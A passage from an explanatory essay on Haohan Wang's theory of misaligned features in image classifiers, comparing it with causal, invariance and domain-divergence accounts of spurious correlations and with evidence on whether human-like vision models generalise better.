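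In the other approach, large pretrained models replace the person. *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, including Wang, 2023; published at the ICLR conference in 2024) uses an image generator to alter a test picture step by step to raise the tested model's loss. After each step, three pretrained models vote on whether the picture still shows the original class. If the vote fails, the program goes back one step and stops. The robustness score is the model's accuracy on the altered pictures divided by its accuracy on the originals.

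This test doesn't require a list of misaligned features, because the voters approximate the human rule instead. A ResNet-50 scored 40.1% and a Swin transformer 67.3%. Another ResNet-50, trained on images with artificially changed textures, also scored 40.1%, although it beat the ordinary one on a standard set of corrupted images by 45.2% to 39.2%. Its training had helped with the distortions in that set but not with the test's search, which could also change shapes.

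The weakness is that the voters may rely on the same features as the tested model. If they all rely on the same fine detail, an alteration that removes it will also change the vote. The program then discards the picture as no longer showing the object, and the tested model looks more robust than it is. This is a realistic worry because there is evidence that a large OpenCLIP model agrees better with people once its images are blurred. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are biased towards the voters, and they use several voters to reduce the problem. They also state that it is impossible to create knowledge of the right labels "with nothing but data", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim about WR.

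### What large pretrained models change

Models trained on web images have since made much larger gains than the methods in the 2022 comparison. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model trained on billions of captioned images. Without training on ImageNet's labelled examples, the model averaged 86.6% over six test sets, including ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. The average also includes ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the score on sketches alone could be quite different.

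Such models have probably seen many sketches already. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to separate natural images from "renditions" such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They then ran the classifiers on LAION-200M, a web collection that researchers use to train CLIP, a popular image and text model. At least 7.9% of the collection, or about 16 million images, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. An earlier study had removed near-duplicates of the test images from the web data and found that CLIP still did well, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions.

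Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP only on 57 million natural images, and it did noticeably worse on renditions. They conclude that much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles came from training on those styles. Their percentages are for LAION, but Meta's model also learned from web images, so its score is weak evidence about how it would handle a style it had never seen.

This fits Wang's argument rather well. A rule that depends on photographic texture can't correctly label millions of sketches and paintings, so training on them pushes the model towards a different rule, even if nobody has identified texture as the problem. Hand-chosen alterations were still useful at this scale. Bolya and colleagues found that random crops, colour changes and flips raised their robustness average by 0.7 points, and accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of objects in unlikely settings, by 2.4.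 Anyone who chooses such an alteration is assuming that it doesn't change the correct label.

Web data can only supply counterexamples that exist on the web. Delzer and Bender recall a model that appeared to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on markers that differed between hospitals. X-rays from hospitals where the markers and the disease were unrelated could have exposed this, as could someone who noticed the markers. More sketches and holiday photographs would not have exposed it.

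## Rival accounts and the meaning of "spurious"

The hospital markers on the X-rays are an easy case because a researcher can object to them on any of four grounds: they have nothing to do with the lungs, they mislead the model at other hospitals, no doctor would diagnose from them, and the mistakes could hurt patients. Wang's theory now rests on the third ground, whether a person would use the feature, though it didn't at first. Most other researchers prefer a different ground.

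### From "spurious" to "misaligned"

A January 2021 draft of the theory used the term "spurious correlations" for features tied to the label in training but not in testing. Wang's September 2021 thesis refers to superficial features instead, though one figure still contrasts a "spurious" labelling function with a "desired" one. The 2022 paper calls the features misaligned and defines the fault by what a data annotator considers similar.

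The definition changed along with the terminology. The thesis's problem setup requires the unwanted rule to fit the source data and fail on the target data. In 2022, Wang and colleagues kept only the first requirement, so f_m counts as misaligned whether or not it works on other data. They still expect it to fail on most new data, but the definition no longer requires this.

This is convenient for a developer who has no target data, because an annotator can already say that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf, while nobody can check whether a correlation will break in photographs that don't exist yet. But the new definition also covers features that never cause trouble. If every wolf the model is ever shown stands on snow, relying on the snow is harmless, yet c(θ) still counts it.

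The proof uses f_h only as a rule that gives the correct label on both distributions, so it would also hold for a "causal" or "stable" rule in place of a human one. A person is needed to decide which of two rules is f_h, and the rival accounts mostly disagree about this choice.

### Four grounds for the same complaint

Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how researchers make the choice. (This Wang is Skyler Wang, of McGill University's sociology department.) They searched for papers on spurious correlations, spurious features and shortcuts, and recorded the authors' reasons for objecting to a correlation. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, but very few of the 287 papers relied on that definition.

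| Ground | What a model should use | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generalisability | Correlations that hold in unseen data | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | Correlations that bear on the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | Correlations that do no social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | Correlations a person would use | 53 (18%) |
| Causality | Correlations that reflect a cause | 12 (4%) |

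A paper could count under several grounds. Haohan Wang's ground is the least common of the main four, although the search may have missed papers that, like his, mostly use other terms.

The grounds for calling a correlation spurious often conflict. Bell and Wang point out that the height of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Raising the tide wouldn't light up the sky, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable and could be used to predict one from the other reasonably well. They also give the example of a toxicity filter that treats mentions of minority groups as a warning sign because online abuse often mentions them. That correlation is real and lasting, but a filter that uses it also removes innocent posts.

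A cue that people use can also fail. Doctors insert chest drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a drain on an X-ray suggests the condition to a doctor as well as to a model. But the cue doesn't help a model find untreated patients, because they have no drains. Wang's theory can't describe a human rule that fails in this way, since assumption A2 makes the human label correct on every input.

Another question is whose judgement counts. Bell and Wang object that human-likeness presupposes a settled account of human vision, while most psychological research draws on Western, educated participants and some findings about perception change in other societies. Haohan Wang's appeal to the annotator avoids much of this objection, though not all of it, because it needs only the people who labelled one dataset. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (Liu, Chaudhary and Wang, 2023), a survey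 from Haohan Wang's group, uses photographs of sea turtles and tortoises in which most of the turtles have blue water behind them. A marine biologist would go by the feet or the shell, but an annotator without that training might well go by the water and produce the same labels. The dataset would not show which feature either had used.

Judging features by how well they generalise also requires a human choice, though it looks more objective. No useful correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, so someone has to decide which new data matter instead of deciding directly which features do. Bell and Wang found that authors rarely specify these data. Liu and colleagues likewise insist that a robustness study must state what the model should be robust against.

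### The distance between distributions

Researchers in domain adaptation study models trained on one distribution and used on another. Their usual explanation for a drop in accuracy is that the two distributions are far apart, and many of their results have the form

target error ≤ source error + D + λ + φ′

Here φ′ is a margin for the limited sample, like φ in Wang's bound. The term λ is the combined error, on source and target, of the single model that does best on both together. If one rule is correct everywhere and the set of candidate models is large enough to contain it, λ is 0. The remaining term, D, is the domain divergence. To compute it, a researcher looks for the function that best separates source examples from target examples, choosing among functions that mark where two candidate models disagree. Then

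D = 1 − (share of source examples taken for target + share of target examples taken for source)

If the best function misplaces 5% of each, D is 0.90. If it can do no better than chance, D is 0.

A major advantage of D is that it requires only unlabelled examples from the target, not knowledge of what the misaligned features are. D also covers the case where Wang's first theorem fails, in which a model trained on cats and salmon is tested only on dolphins and c(θ) is 0 even though every answer is wrong. Models that can recognise a dolphin can also separate those two datasets perfectly, so D is 1 and the bound correctly allows for total failure.

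Wang and colleagues compare the two measures in Theorem 3.2:

c(θ) ≤ D + q(θ)

The extra term q(θ) is the share of target examples that the model labels correctly but would mislabel after some change to the misaligned features. The theorem uses A2 to A4 and requires the candidate models to include the exact opposite of f_h. Its proof has the same weakness as the first one, because it needs frequencies to match, but A4 provides only coverage.

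If q(θ) is 0, c(θ) can't be larger than D. Wang and colleagues think this likely for an arbitrary target dataset, since a misaligned rule will rarely carry over. But with two labels, even a useless rule is right about half the time. Suppose, in their example of triangles and circles, that the source contains only red triangles and blue circles, that the target contains all four combinations equally often, and that shape and colour are the only features. Half the target examples then look exactly like source examples, so D is 0.5.

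| Rule the model learned | c(θ) | D | q(θ) | Actual target error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The theorem holds in both rows. For the colour rule, D gives the target error exactly and c(θ) gives twice that. For the shape rule, c(θ) is exact and D is far too high. D depends only on the two datasets and the set of candidate models, so it is the same for a good model and a bad one and cannot help a developer choose between them. The developer can use c(θ) to identify the good one. This seems a better argument for c(θ) than the claim that it is smaller.

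The appendix experiments fit this reading, since c(θ) was "often" the closer estimate of the test error. On synthetic data, Wang and colleagues compared ordinary training with training on data in which they had randomised the misleading features. On handwritten digits, they compared ordinary with adversarial training. The misleading features in the synthetic data become pure noise at test time, so a model that relies on them would still give many lucky answers. Lucky answers remove the guarantee, so "often" is about as much as we could expect from the theorem.

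### Causes and invariance

A causal account relies on an experiment instead of the annotator's opinion. A feature is a cause if changing it changes the label. Other features may still predict the label, but only while whatever links them to it stays in place. Invariance accounts apply the same idea to data from several sources, by finding features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. Bell and Wang quote an influential invariance paper by Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), which calls a correlation spurious if there is no reason to expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past.

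Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove, without reference to people, that a model generalises under changing correlations if its output is independent of the spurious attributes within each class. (This Wang is also not Haohan Wang.) For example, the outputs for red and blue triangles should have the same distribution. They also propose a measure of how far a model departs from this condition, and show that this measure controls the error on new data.

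The main strength of these accounts is that they explain why a feature should keep working. A mechanism that produces the label in one place will probably produce it in another. People's use of a feature doesn't by itself explain this. It is good evidence that the feature will keep working for animals and everyday objects, which people have seen in many settings, but much weaker evidence for things people seldom see.

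The causes are hard to find in a fixed collection of photographs, because nobody can go back and move the wolves onto grass. If every source triangle is red, there are no blue triangles to compare, so every model passes the test of Yi and colleagues on the source data. A2 describes this setting. Someone would have to supply blue triangles or know in advance that colour doesn't matter.

For photographs labelled by hand, the causal account and Wang's are nearly the same. Liu and colleagues propose that the pixels cause the annotators to label the image as they do, because it isn't obvious whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image, and they find neither natural. Their proposal can be tested by changing the picture and asking the annotator again. If the answer is still "wolf" after the snow is removed, snow is not a cause. Changing the animal's face and build may alter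 the answer. The causal features are then the ones the annotator uses, which is what Wang means by the active set of f_h.

The accounts disagree when the label comes from a source other than the human observer. If a biopsy decides whether a tumour is malignant, the features that matter are those connected with the disease, and a radiologist may be looking at the wrong ones.

Liu and colleagues organise their survey around the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level is association, such as how often snow and wolves appear together. The next is intervention, such as the effect of adding snow to a picture. The highest is the counterfactual, such as how the annotator would have labelled a particular picture if it had contained no snow. Ordinary training uses only the lowest level. The survey covers adversarial robustness, fairness and interpretability as well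 as performance on new data. It puts "causal" and "spurious" in quotation marks because the preferred features depend on the purpose. In fairness research, the preferred features need not be causal in the usual sense.

The survey reaches a similar conclusion to the 2022 paper. Liu and colleagues argue that trustworthy machine learning "cannot be studied without prior knowledge" of what the stakeholders want, so anyone with an interest in the system, rather than the annotator alone, now decides which features count as spurious. They also found that methods from different traditions reduce to nearly the same equations. For example, domain-adversarial networks and Wang's method against texture differ mainly in what the side model predicts. The choice of account therefore affects which features a developer removes much more than the method of removing them.

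### Predictive features that people can't see

Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, deny that a model makes a mistake when it uses patterns people can't perceive. They changed images very slightly so that a trained network assigned each one to a different class, then relabelled the images with those classes. The new labels looked plainly wrong to people, but a new network trained on these images did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. The invisible patterns must therefore carry real information about the classes. Training rewards accuracy, and by that standard a model would be wrong to ignore them.

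Wang accepts most of this. The frequency experiments also suggested that fine detail can predict labels on held-out images, and the thesis includes a disclaimer that superficial features may be useful when accuracy on the same distribution is the main goal. They disagree over what to call the behaviour, which depends on where someone will use the model. The invisible features help it sort more images from the same source but become a fault when the source changes.

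The 2022 paper also suggests that making models resistant to adversarial attacks may be a matter of countering such features. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi complicated this in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (NeurIPS 2022), which found that spurious correlations can improve adversarial robustness, provided they persist at test time. One plausible reason is that an attacker is allowed to change each pixel only slightly, which is enough to disturb fine detail but not to turn a meadow into a lake, so a model that relies on the background is harder to attack. They also found that adversarially trained classifiers relied on backgrounds more than ordinary ones did. Resistance to attack is therefore poor evidence that a model uses the features a person would.

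### Features a model can't do without

Some unwanted correlations involve features that the task requires. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation often signals a contradiction, as in "I love dogs" and "I don't love dogs". A model that learns to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees "don't" will fail on "I love dogs" and "I don't love cats", which are compatible. Ignoring "don't" would not solve the problem, because the model would then miss the contradiction in the first pair.

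Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish irrelevant features from those that are necessary for a label but not sufficient. The name of a famous film may correlate with good reviews, but replacing it with another name doesn't change the reviewer's opinion. Negation, however, is necessary for many contradictions, though not sufficient. Similarly, in images, stripes help to identify a zebra but also appear on pedestrian crossings.

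This is a serious problem for c(θ). If negation is treated as the misaligned feature, even a model that follows the human rule perfectly can have a high c(θ). Deleting "don't" from the first pair leaves two identical sentences, so the model rightly stops answering "contradiction", but the formula compares its new answer with the old label and counts a failure. Training to lower c(θ) would then make the model worse. Wang and colleagues avoid this by requiring that changes to the misaligned features never alter the correct label, which excludes negation from the theory.

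The remedy is also different. Adding pairs in which negation appears without a contradiction would leave the feature available and teach the model when negation matters, whereas a penalty that strips information about negation from the encoder would ruin the model.

### Whether human-like models are more robust

This leaves open whether models that resemble people do better on new data. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, tested this on 491 vision models. They measured how well each model's internal similarities between images agreed with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. One of their measures is how often the model and people agreed on questions such as whether a picture is closer to a second picture than to a third.

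Models that agreed more with people were more accurate on ImageNet-A, on a collection of artistic renditions and on Wang's ImageNet-Sketch. The relationship remained after Sucholutsky and Griffiths adjusted for accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, so better general performance alone doesn't explain it. This is probably the broadest support for Wang's view, but it is a correlation among existing models. These models differ in design and training, and either difference could produce both the agreement and the robustness. Similarity judgements also don't show which features a model uses to choose a label.

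The results for few-shot learning, in which a model learns new classes from a handful of examples, were less tidy. Models with high or low agreement did better than those in the middle. Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted this from a simple argument. Imagine a teacher who describes a new object by answering yes-or-no questions about what it resembles, and a student whose sense of similarity reverses a share ε of the answers. The number of answers the student needs grows in proportion to

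1 / (1 − H(ε)), where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

At ε = 0.1 the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as a perfectly aligned one, and at ε = 0.3 about 8.4 times as many. At ε = 0.5 the answers carry no information. At ε = 0.9 the factor is 1.9 again, because the student can reverse every answer. A model that used different features from people would have an ε nearer 0.5 than 1, so reversal probably doesn't explain why the least aligned real models did well. Whatever the explanation, Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment with people is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary.

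Wang's thesis contains a more direct test, because it changes the training of a single model. Wang took AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and trained it further with a penalty for relying on small local patches, which should push it towards the overall shape a person would notice. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 12.0% to 13.1%. Both versions got 5,025 images right, the original alone got another 1,098, and the new version alone got 1,617. Some of the gains look like what Wang hoped for. The original had mistaken an Afghan hound for a mop, presumably because of the fur, and a stethoscope for a hook. But the new version mistook keyboards with missing keys for crossword puzzles, an error a person might find understandable. Part of the 1.1-point gain may come from the extra training rather than the penalty.

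Resembling people can also be a disadvantage. As Wolff and colleagues noted, models now outperform people on some kinds of distorted images, so a model that copied human vision faithfully would copy its weaknesses.

Wang and colleagues answer "Probably no" to the question of whether a model's understanding must always match a person's, and they limit their argument to situations where the match is essential. The exception they give is molecular science, where there may be no human rule to serve as f_h. A chemist often can't tell by looking at a compound whether it will be toxic, so the label has to come from a laboratory measurement. The same is true of much of the genomic data that Wang's group now works with.
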